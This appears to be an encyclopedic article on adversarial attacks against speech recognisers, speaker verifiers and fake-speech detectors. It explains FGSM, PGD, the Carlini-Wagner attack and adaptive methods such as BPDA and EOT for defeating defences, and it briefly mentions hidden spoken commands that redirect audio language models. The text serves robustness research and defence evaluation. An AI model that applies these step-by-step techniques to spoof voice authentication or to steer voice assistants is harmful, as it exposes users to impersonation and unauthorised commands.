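# Adaptive adversarial attacks on speech systems and the efficiency of adversarial examples

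## Speech systems and how adversarial examples fool them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In speech systems the input is a recording. A person hears an ordinary sentence or a few seconds of music, while the software produces a different transcript, accepts the wrong speaker or classifies a synthetic voice as real. Researchers first studied adversarial examples mainly in image recognition and applied the methods to audio in the later 2010s. Developers responded with defences, and attackers responded with adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Attacks also vary widely in the resources they need. Some take an hour of computing for a single clip, others take thousands of trial inputs, and research on efficiency tries to reduce both.

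### The systems under attack

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) break this process into steps in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems. The software filters the recording and cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. It then computes a short list of numbers for each frame, most often mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the sound on a scale modelled on human hearing. A neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for each character, and a decoder uses the probabilities to pick a sentence. Newer recognisers often combine several of these steps in one network.

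Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A network maps each recording to an embedding, a vector that represents the speaker, and the system stores one embedding when a user enrols. At login, the system compares the new embedding with the stored one and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

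Fake-speech detectors, also called anti-spoofing countermeasures, distinguish live speech from speech that is synthesised, voice-converted or replayed. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) cites one attack on them from 2019 and another from 2025. Since a detector is often used to protect a speaker verifier, an attacker with a cloned voice may have to fool both. Kamel and colleagues express this task as minimising a loss for the verifier plus λ times a loss for the detector, where λ sets the weight of the detector loss.

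Language models that take audio are the newest target. They combine an audio encoder with a large language model and answer in free text, so an attacker can attack the instructions the model follows as well as the words it transcribes. Kamel and colleagues note that spoken commands hidden in a recording can redirect the model's answer, and they say research on this threat is only beginning.

### Perturbations, goals and access

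A computer stores a recording as a list of numbers, x, commonly with 16,000 samples per second. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of the same length to produce the adversarial example, x + δ. The perturbation must change the model's output in the way the attacker wants, but be small enough that a listener notices little or nothing.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific output chosen by the attacker. If the recording contains the word "lock", an untargeted attack succeeds with any other transcript, but a targeted attack might require "open". Against a speaker verifier, a targeted attack gets the attacker accepted as a specific person. Untargeted attacks on transcription can be of little use because a single misspelling counts as success.

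How the attacker finds δ depends on access. With white-box access the attacker holds the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which tell how the output would change with each audio sample. Black-box access hides the parameters, and the difficulty then depends on what the system returns:

- With scores, such as a similarity value or a probability for each transcript, the attacker can send many slightly different inputs and estimate a gradient from the differences. Each input sent is a query.
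- With decisions only, the attacker gets an accept, a reject or a bare transcript. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists an attack named Occam that works against cloud services on this basis.
- With no queries at all, the attacker has to build the example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. This is a transfer attack.

Researchers label these levels inconsistently. Kamel and colleagues use "grey-box" for access to scores and "black-box" for access to decisions alone. Abdullah and colleagues use "grey-box" for knowledge of some of the system's components, and "no-box" for an attacker who does not even know what task the system performs.

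An attack's success also depends on how the audio reaches the system. In a digital attack, the system receives the audio file directly, with every sample intact. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone records it, so echoes, background noise and imperfect equipment can distort it. Kamel and colleagues report that one attack on a speaker verifier succeeded in 98% of digital simulations and 50% of tests with real playback, although the attackers had included an estimate of room echo in the optimisation.

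### How large is the perturbation?

The simplest measure is the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any one sample. In 16-bit audio the samples run from −32,768 to 32,767, so an L∞ limit of 100 means that no sample moves by more than 100 of these units. The same number is less audible in a loud recording than in a quiet one, and for that reason many papers also give the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording, in decibels:

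$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

The value is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech, and it falls as the perturbation gets quieter. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

In a recording whose loudest sample is near 14,900, a perturbation of at most 81 has a ratio to that peak of about 0.0054, or roughly −45 dB, and a perturbation of 500 has a ratio of about 0.034, or roughly −29 dB. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) needed an average L∞ of 81 to control the transcripts of an undefended recogniser, and they call a perturbation of 500 fairly perceptible. For comparison, −31 dB is roughly the difference in level between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking in it.

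Both measures depend on the loudest sample alone. A click of height 500 that lasts for one sample gets the same value as a hiss of height 500 that runs through the whole clip. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) separates the two, because it compares total energy:

$$SNR = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here a higher number means a quieter perturbation, so the sign is opposite to that of relative loudness. None of these measures accounts for how people hear, such as the way loud speech can cover a noise that would be obvious in a pause.

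### Scoring a transcript against audio

To make a recogniser output a chosen sentence, the attacker needs a measure of how far the audio is from producing that sentence, and the measure must vary smoothly with the audio samples. For many recognisers, the attacker can use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss they were trained with.

The network gives character probabilities for each frame, but nobody has marked which frame holds which letter. To deal with this, CTC adds a blank symbol to the alphabet and considers every way of spreading the sentence over the frames (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). Each alignment has one symbol per frame and is read by merging repeated symbols, then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank, "h e l – l o" gives "hello", while "h e l l o" gives "helo".

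The probability of a transcript Y given audio X is the sum over all alignments that reduce to Y, and each alignment's probability is the product of its frame probabilities:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \to Y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose a recording has two frames and the transcript is "a". The alignments "a a", "a –" and "– a" all reduce to this transcript, where "–" is the blank. If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the blank 0.3 and 0.4, the probabilities of the three alignments add up to 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If a change to the audio makes "a" more likely in either frame at the expense of other letters, the loss falls.

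Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. Hannun puts the number at around 10^40 for 100 frames and 50 characters. A dynamic programming algorithm avoids listing them by merging alignments that have produced the same output by the same frame. Since the loss consists of sums and products, it has a gradient that the attacker can follow back through the network and the feature extraction to the audio samples. The attacker then lowers the loss by adjusting the audio, rather than the parameters as in training.

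### One gradient step, then many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how changes too small to notice can affect a model's output. If the model multiplies its input by weights w, adding a perturbation δ shifts the result by w·δ. When every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to a total shift of εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. This total can be large even when ε is small, because n can be very large. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

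Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats a neural network as if it were linear near x. It takes one step of size ε in every sample. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the two versions side by side:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$
$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

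Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The first version raises the loss L for the correct output y, and the second lowers it for the attacker's target t. The attack needs only one gradient computation. Kamel and colleagues report that in 2018 FGSM raised a neural speaker verifier's false positive rate from 4.88% to 94.63%.

A single step is still a crude search. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work showed that FGSM underestimates how badly a model can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the standard test, takes many small steps of size α and corrects the result after each:

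$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y))\big)$$

The projection Π brings the perturbation back within the size limit. For an L∞ limit it does this by clipping, so with a limit of 100 and steps of 10, a change that grows from 95 to 105 is cut back to 100. Each step uses a new gradient, so the attack can follow a curve, whereas FGSM moves in a straight line. The 2017 paper proposes that a network robust to PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, and supports this with experiments. Kamel and colleagues report that iterative attacks of this kind cut the accuracy of speaker systems to nearly zero with changes of at most 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 (about 33 units in 16-bit audio).

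### The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2018

Transcription proved harder to attack. Earlier "hidden voice commands" required new, synthetic audio, and an attack called Houdini could steer a recogniser only to phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, were the first to make a recogniser transcribe any recording they tried as any phrase they chose. They had white-box access to the recogniser, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which is a recurrent network trained with CTC.

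Carlini and Wagner first tried the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen one. Near the original recording, the FGSM direction lowered the CTC loss faster than the direction toward a known adversarial example. Along the FGSM direction, however, the loss flattened out well before the transcript changed to the target. They attributed this to the feature extraction and the many recurrent steps, which make the system much less linear than an image classifier.

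Ideally the attacker would look for the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ equals the target t. Gradient descent handles that badly, because a transcript either matches or does not. Carlini and Wagner, who had attacked image classifiers in a similar way in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to } dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

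The first term keeps the perturbation's energy low, the second pushes the transcript towards the target, and c sets the balance between them. The limit τ starts high. Each time the optimiser finds a δ that produces the target transcript, the attack lowers τ and continues from that δ. It stops when it can't find a quieter solution.

They tested the attack on 100 clips from the Common Voice collection, with ten wrong target phrases for each. Every attempt produced exactly the target phrase, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. Each additional character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion. The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, but needed more computation and a distortion of −20 dB. Removing speech from the transcript was easier, with a distortion below −45 dB.

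A second version lowered the mean to −38 dB by using a different loss. The CTC loss keeps falling as any letter becomes more certain, even one that is already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the transcript reads "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change. The new loss for each frame drops to zero once the wanted symbol is the most likely one. (The formula as printed has its two terms reversed, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) The quieter examples worked reliably only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Beam search, which compares many candidate sentences, often produced a transcript close to the target but not identical to it.

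The attack took about an hour to produce one example on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when it produced ten in parallel. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker, and a little random noise was enough to break the basic ones. The 100% success rate applies to one undefended recogniser, DeepSpeech, which is now an old design.

### Errors, success and detection

Word error rate (WER) is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the system's transcript into the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Character error rate (CER) does the same with letters, although Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer string. If the system transcribes "lock" as "clock", the WER is 100% and their CER is 20%. An untargeted attacker wants a high error rate against the true transcript, while a targeted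 attacker wants a low error rate against the target phrase.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's criterion, which varies between studies. Carlini and Wagner required an exact match. Hussain and colleagues tested a universal perturbation, a single signal that works on many recordings, and counted a success whenever the CER between the old and new transcripts exceeded 0.5. Because the criteria differ, their 81% success rate is not directly comparable to Carlini and Wagner's 100%.

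A speaker verifier can wrongly reject a genuine user or accept an impostor. A stricter threshold makes the first error more common and the second less common. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally frequent. An EER of 50% is no better than random guessing, and Kamel and colleagues list one attack that raised the EER to that level without white-box access.

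The ROC curve of an adversarial-example detector plots the share of attacks it catches against the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags, as the detection threshold varies. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial example a more suspicious score than a random clean recording. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Hussain and colleagues count a defence as completely broken at 0.5 or below. A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms for practical use. Nearly all the commands a voice assistant receives are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate would annoy its users. Hussain and colleagues therefore also compare how many attacks each detector catches when false alarms are close to zero.

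## What makes an attack adaptive

Carlini and Wagner attacked a speech recogniser that had no defence. A defended system might filter the recording, add random noise before transcription, or run a detector that rejects suspicious audio. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the perturbation against the model and the defence together.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the developers have completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model (the statement of what an attacker knows and may change). If the developers later modify the defence, an adaptive attack must account for the new version.

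Suppose a defence g processes each recording before the model f transcribes it, and a loss L measures how far the output is from the target t. The two kinds of attacker then solve different problems, both with the perturbation limited to size ε:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) \quad \text{(non-adaptive)}$$
$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,t\big) \quad \text{(adaptive)}$$

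If the defence is a detector, the attacker has to get past it as well as change the transcript. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give an example from speech. The detector transcribes the opening part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In ordinary speech the two agree, but an attacker who optimises only the full transcript has no reason to make them agree. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

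$$L(x') = L\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{pre}),\,t_{pre}\big)$$

Here x′ is the altered recording, x′_pre is its opening part, and t_pre is the matching start of the target. Because the detector could choose its cutting point at random, the attack optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once. Every attempt produced the target and passed the detector, but this success rate means little because the size of the perturbation was not limited. The distortion is more informative, with a median L∞ of 46, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser.

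This attack uses no new techniques. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, classes an attack as adaptive if it aims to get around a specific defence, whatever techniques it uses.

### How much the attacker knows

The 2020 taxonomy by Abdullah and colleagues separates what an attacker knows about the speech system from what the attacker knows about the defence. Labels such as white-box and black-box cover only the speech system. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence's strategy and parameters, while a non-adaptive attacker knows neither. Any viable defence has to stop non-adaptive attackers, and a strong one stops adaptive attackers too. Of the five speech defences they list, Abdullah and colleagues credit only one with stopping both, a detector that checks whether a loudspeaker produced the sound. They credit the detector that compares transcripts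 with stopping only non-adaptive attackers, and they found no information for the other three.

Between those two extremes there are several degrees of knowledge:

- **None.** The attacker doesn't know that the defence exists and attacks the model alone. Researchers often call such an attack oblivious.
- **Type.** The attacker knows, for instance, that the system compresses audio, but not with which settings, and has to guess them.
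- **Forward access.** The attacker can run the defence and see what comes out, but can't compute gradients through it.
- **Parameters.** The attacker has the complete defence, including its gradients.
- **Random seed.** If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can predict the exact noise it will add.

Athalye and colleagues assume that attackers know the distribution of the random choices but not the seed or the values drawn. This knowledge is often enough to break a defence. The developers of one set of image defences attributed much of the defences' success to attackers not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defences to 0%.

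In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much some of these degrees help an attacker. They studied image classifiers that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still got right. The attacker with forward access trained a substitute network to imitate the compressor and used the substitute's gradients.

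| Compression method | No attack | Attacker unaware of defence | Forward access | Full access, true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 47.6 | 35.9 |

JPEG compression is nearly worthless as a defence against an attacker who can merely run it, though it looks good against one who doesn't know about it. The Hyperprior row shows that knowledge of the defence helps only if the attacker uses it well. Hyperprior's true gradients were so uninformative that replacing them with random numbers made almost no difference, which is a case of gradient masking. CRDR, set to fill in realistic detail, kept some real resistance, but accuracy fell from 35.9% under an attack of only ten steps to 19.2% under one of 400 steps, which was run on a smaller sample.

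### Other things that look adaptive

Some optimisers are called adaptive because they adjust their own step size. They would do the same on an undefended model, so using one does not make an attack adaptive to a defence. Tuning the optimiser can still make an attack much stronger. When Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that combines several deliberately diverse image classifiers, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. The defence's developers had already attacked the combined system, but with only ten steps, so the gain came from better optimisation, not from learning more about the defence.

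A black-box search guided by the system's replies, which Abdullah and colleagues call an indirect attack, is harder to classify. If the replies come from the defended system, the search optimises against the defence, even though the attacker may not know there is one. Without that knowledge the attack is not adaptive, and it can fail because of problems that an informed attacker would fix. One randomised image defence resisted two such searches in its developers' tests, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both searches do badly against any randomised defence. An attacker who knew about the randomness could average the replies.

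Over-the-air attackers often optimise a perturbation to work in many simulated rooms. The mathematics can be the same as in an attack on a randomised defence, because both can use EOT. Researchers first proposed EOT for random changes to the input and only later used it against defences. But a room is not a defence, and a perturbation that works in a room can still fail against a detector.

Finally, a defence can be adaptive, meaning that its strength varies. For example, it might filter suspicious recordings more heavily. An attack on such a defence is adaptive only if the attacker accounts for this variation. Räber and colleagues built such an attack for compressors with an adjustable realism setting. They searched for the setting whose gradients reduced accuracy the most, while the defence kept its own setting. Against CRDR, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 35.9% to 34.5%.

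### The argument for adaptive testing

The case for testing defences with adaptive attacks is short:

1. Attackers will learn how a defence works.
2. An attack made without regard to the defence measures only how well that attack does.
3. The failure of such an attack therefore does not show that the system is robust.

The first premise is easy to accept for published research. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences and could get the source code for all of them, either publicly or on request. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

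Another of the thirteen defences illustrates the second premise. It blends each image with several others and averages the classifier's outputs. Accuracy was 63.4% under an oblivious attack and about 57% under the developers' own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same model without the defence scored 42.5%, so the apparent benefit shrank from 21 percentage points to about one.

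The conclusion also depends on an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe. One successful attack breaks a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven randomly resized and padded images, and its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples, though neither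 was close to fully robust.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they chose, using only known techniques. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what their own defence required. Others had written losses so complicated that the optimiser was unlikely to satisfy every part. Räber and colleagues describe a later case of such reuse, in which researchers tested an improved defence only with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

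An appendix to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) directly compares an ordinary attack with an adaptive one. The paper's defence adds random noise to the recording and combines the transcripts of several noisy copies. The ordinary attack was PGD, and the adaptive attack was a version of PGD that averaged gradients over 16 random draws. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, the word error rate was 29% under the ordinary attack and 34% under the adaptive one. At 20 dB, where the perturbation is louder, the rates were 66% and 70%.

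The direction of the gap fits the argument, but the gap is small and the test covers only 100 recordings. There is also some doubt about which defence the numbers describe, because the appendix text gives a noise level of 0.01 and the table gives 0.02. In the full results, the defence named in the table has an error rate of 77% at 20 dB, not 70%, so the true gap may be larger.

### Objections

Testing a defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it shows how bad things could get. If the defence withstands the best attack by someone who knows everything about it, it also withstands attackers who know less. Olivier and Raj give this reason for testing with white-box attacks. But real attackers may know less, so the result can greatly overstate the present danger. Abdullah and colleagues note that companies closely guard the workings of assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and they reasonably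 want researchers to concentrate on attacks that already work in black-box settings. In the table above, CRDR keeps 59.8% accuracy against an unaware attacker and 35.9% against a fully informed one. A company that could keep its defence secret would care more about the higher figure.

The worst-case reading also assumes that the adaptive attack was a good one. A failed attack may simply be weak, as with the true gradients of Hyperprior. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is only blocking the optimiser:

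- One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on distortion still fail sometimes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not increase the success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the tests behind the speech detector because an attack with no limit on added noise sometimes failed. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure pointed to a fault in the attack. But the absence of warning signs proves little about whether an attack is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they don't cover every case.

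Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore evidence of robustness, and the harder the attackers tried, the stronger the evidence. A mathematical certificate gives stronger assurance, but only within its stated limits. The 2021 survey describes a "Shadow Attack" that made changes larger than the certified bound but still hard to see, and obtained a certificate for the wrong answer.

Adaptive attacks make defences hard to compare. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate these attacks, because each defence needs its own. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy under one attack and another keeps 30% under a different attack, the gap may reflect the attackers' skill. Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the worst result for each input. If two attacks each succeed on half the recordings, but on different halves, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone and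 zero when they are combined. This makes scores less dependent on any one attack, but someone still has to design good attacks for each defence. Abdullah and colleagues would also judge a defence by how much it increases the number of queries an attacker needs or the audible distortion, but they found no such figures for any of the five speech defences they reviewed.

### Beating a defence without aiming at it

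An attack can also defeat a defence that its optimisation never took into account. Athalye and colleagues found this with a detector that flags images with unusual local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. The detector's developers had tried an adaptive attack that added this measure to the loss, but it never succeeded. An input's nearest neighbours change as it moves, so following the gradient was an unreliable way to evade the detector.

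Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the loss. They made adversarial examples that the original classifier misclassified with high confidence, which reduced its accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these examples as harmless, almost the same as the 98% of unaltered images it passed.

This attack is not adaptive under a definition that requires optimisation against the whole defended system, and Athalye and colleagues describe it as "completely oblivious" to the detector. But they chose high-confidence examples after studying the detector and understanding why its gradient was useless, so they used their knowledge of the defence to choose the attack, though not to optimise it. Someone who had made the same images before the detector existed would have beaten it without knowing anything about it.

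This result is worse for the detector than a break by an adaptive attack, because the detector fails even against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Oblivious attacks can't show that a defence is good, but they are still worth running because they can expose a bad one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend using them as a sanity check and reporting the results in an appendix.

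## How an attack is optimised through a defence

An adaptive attacker using gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with each audio sample after the recording has gone through both the defence and the model. With g again as the defence and f as the model, the chain rule gives this gradient as a product:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),t\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u),t\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

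The right-hand factor is the gradient of the undefended model, computed at the processed recording u. The other factor, J_g, is the Jacobian of the defence, a table of how much each output sample changes when each input sample changes.

If the defence is differentiable, standard software computes the whole product, and the attacker can run projected gradient descent (PGD) as before. For example, a filter might replace each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Each input sample then contributes a third of its value to three output samples, so its gradient is the average of the gradients at those three. Filters like this offer little protection. In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked a speech-command recogniser behind five simple defences, including smoothing, downsampling and a low-pass filter. After 100 steps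 of PGD, the recogniser got 1% of commands right with any of the five, the same as with no defence.

Other defences have a Jacobian that is zero, random or too computationally demanding to calculate. Detectors instead add a second condition that the attack must meet.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient while the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this:

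- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the samples.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If each of 20 stages halves the gradient, about a millionth of it is left at the end.

The warning signs in the previous section work by comparing attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so a black-box attack should never do better than the best white-box one. A larger perturbation limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so it should never lower the success rate, and a much larger limit should raise it. If the results are in the wrong order, the optimiser has missed some adversarial examples.

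Thermometer encoding is an image defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, and their own white-box attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy. But adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, which showed that the white-box attack had missed examples that worked. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 30% by using a better gradient. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

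An attack that gains nothing from extra steps may have found the best perturbation available, or it may be stuck. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack stopped falling after about 70 steps of PGD, and they took this as a sign that the attack was almost optimal. A masked gradient could produce the same flat curve. Athalye and colleagues list a stricter sign of masked gradients, which is that a one-step attack does better than an iterative one. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. Running enough steps rules out too few steps as the cause of a failed attack, but the attack can still fail because its gradient is bad.

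### Substitute gradients

Suppose a defence rounds each 16-bit sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Samples of 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,024. Lowering the sample to 895 changes the output to 768, but the derivative at 1,000 is zero, so an attacker can't tell from it that changing the sample has any effect.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets around this by running the real defence forwards and using the derivative of a smooth substitute backwards. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It suits any defence whose output stays close to its input, as with noise removal or compression. The Jacobian then drops out of the chain rule:

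$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),t\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u),t\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

This special case is the straight-through estimator. In the rounding example, suppose the model's gradient at 1,024 favours a lower value. The attacker lowers the sample a little at each step, and the output stays at 1,024 until the sample passes 896, then drops to 768. With a perturbation limit of 100, the sample would stop at 900, before reaching that boundary. The substitute gradient would still point downwards, because it contains no information about where the rounding boundaries are. The attack would have to rely on other samples that start closer to a boundary.

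If the output of the defence doesn't resemble its input, the attacker needs a closer substitute. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. An encoded classifier without adversarial training had kept 50% accuracy under the developers' own attack. BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same perturbation limit. A substitute can also be a trained network, like the imitation compressors that Räber and colleagues used. Substitutes can also help when the defence is differentiable but its true gradient is of little use.

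BPDA often needs more steps because the substitute's gradient points each step in a slightly wrong direction. The attacker must also keep the real defence in the forward pass and use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence. The attack was then optimised against the substitute, and the result did not carry over to the real defence.

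BPDA can fall short even when used correctly. Defense-GAN, an image defence, replaces each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues first tried reparameterisation, a change of variables that let them search only among images the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, but the real one searches imperfectly for the closest image, and it altered the adversarial examples they found enough that the attack failed. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of inputs. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke partially rather than completely.

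### Averaging over random draws

If a defence adds random noise, the gradient from one run describes a version of the defence that will probably never occur again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average loss over all the random choices instead. Writing g_r for the defence with random draw r, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k draws:

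$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)),t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f(g_r(x)),t)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)),t\big)$$

The standard error of an average of k independent draws is the standard deviation of one draw divided by √k. Averaging 15 draws therefore reduces the standard error by a factor of about 3.9 but takes 15 times as much work.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the benefit of averaging over random draws depends on how often it corrects a sign. Suppose the true gradient for one audio sample is 0.2 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign about 58% of the time, an average of 15 draws about 78%, and an average of 60 draws about 94%. Because a single draw is slightly better than chance, an attack that takes one fresh draw per step can also make progress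 if it takes many steps. The attacker has to divide the available computation between more draws per step and more steps.

The random draws must be new at each step. The developers of the image defence that randomly resizes and pads its input had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted, producing images that fooled the classifier under those patterns but not under others. Against a different defence, which randomly switches off neurons, they found that ten draws per step were enough for a useful gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. Its developers had tested only a single step with a single draw. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when the attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

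Olivier and Raj combined EOT with the straight-through estimator in speech recognition. One version of their noise-adding defence passes the noisy recording through a speech enhancer that has no usable gradient. At each step the attack:

1. makes 16 noisy copies of the current adversarial example,
2. runs each copy through the real enhancer and the recogniser,
3. computes the gradient of the loss at the enhanced audio and treats the enhancer's derivative as the identity,
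4. averages the 16 gradients and takes one PGD step.

With 50 steps, this requires 800 forward and backward passes per recording, compared with 50 for an attack that uses one draw per step. The extra passes raised the word error rate slightly, as described in the previous section.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Its best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Each step averaged the loss over 40 simulated views, up to 80% of which were reused from the previous step because new ones were slow to compute. The √k rule assumes independent draws, so over several steps 40 partly reused views provide less new information than 40 fresh ones.

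They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An image that has to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling must be altered more than one that only has to survive rotation. The same effect appears in speech when an attacker wants a recording to work in many rooms.

### Simulated rooms

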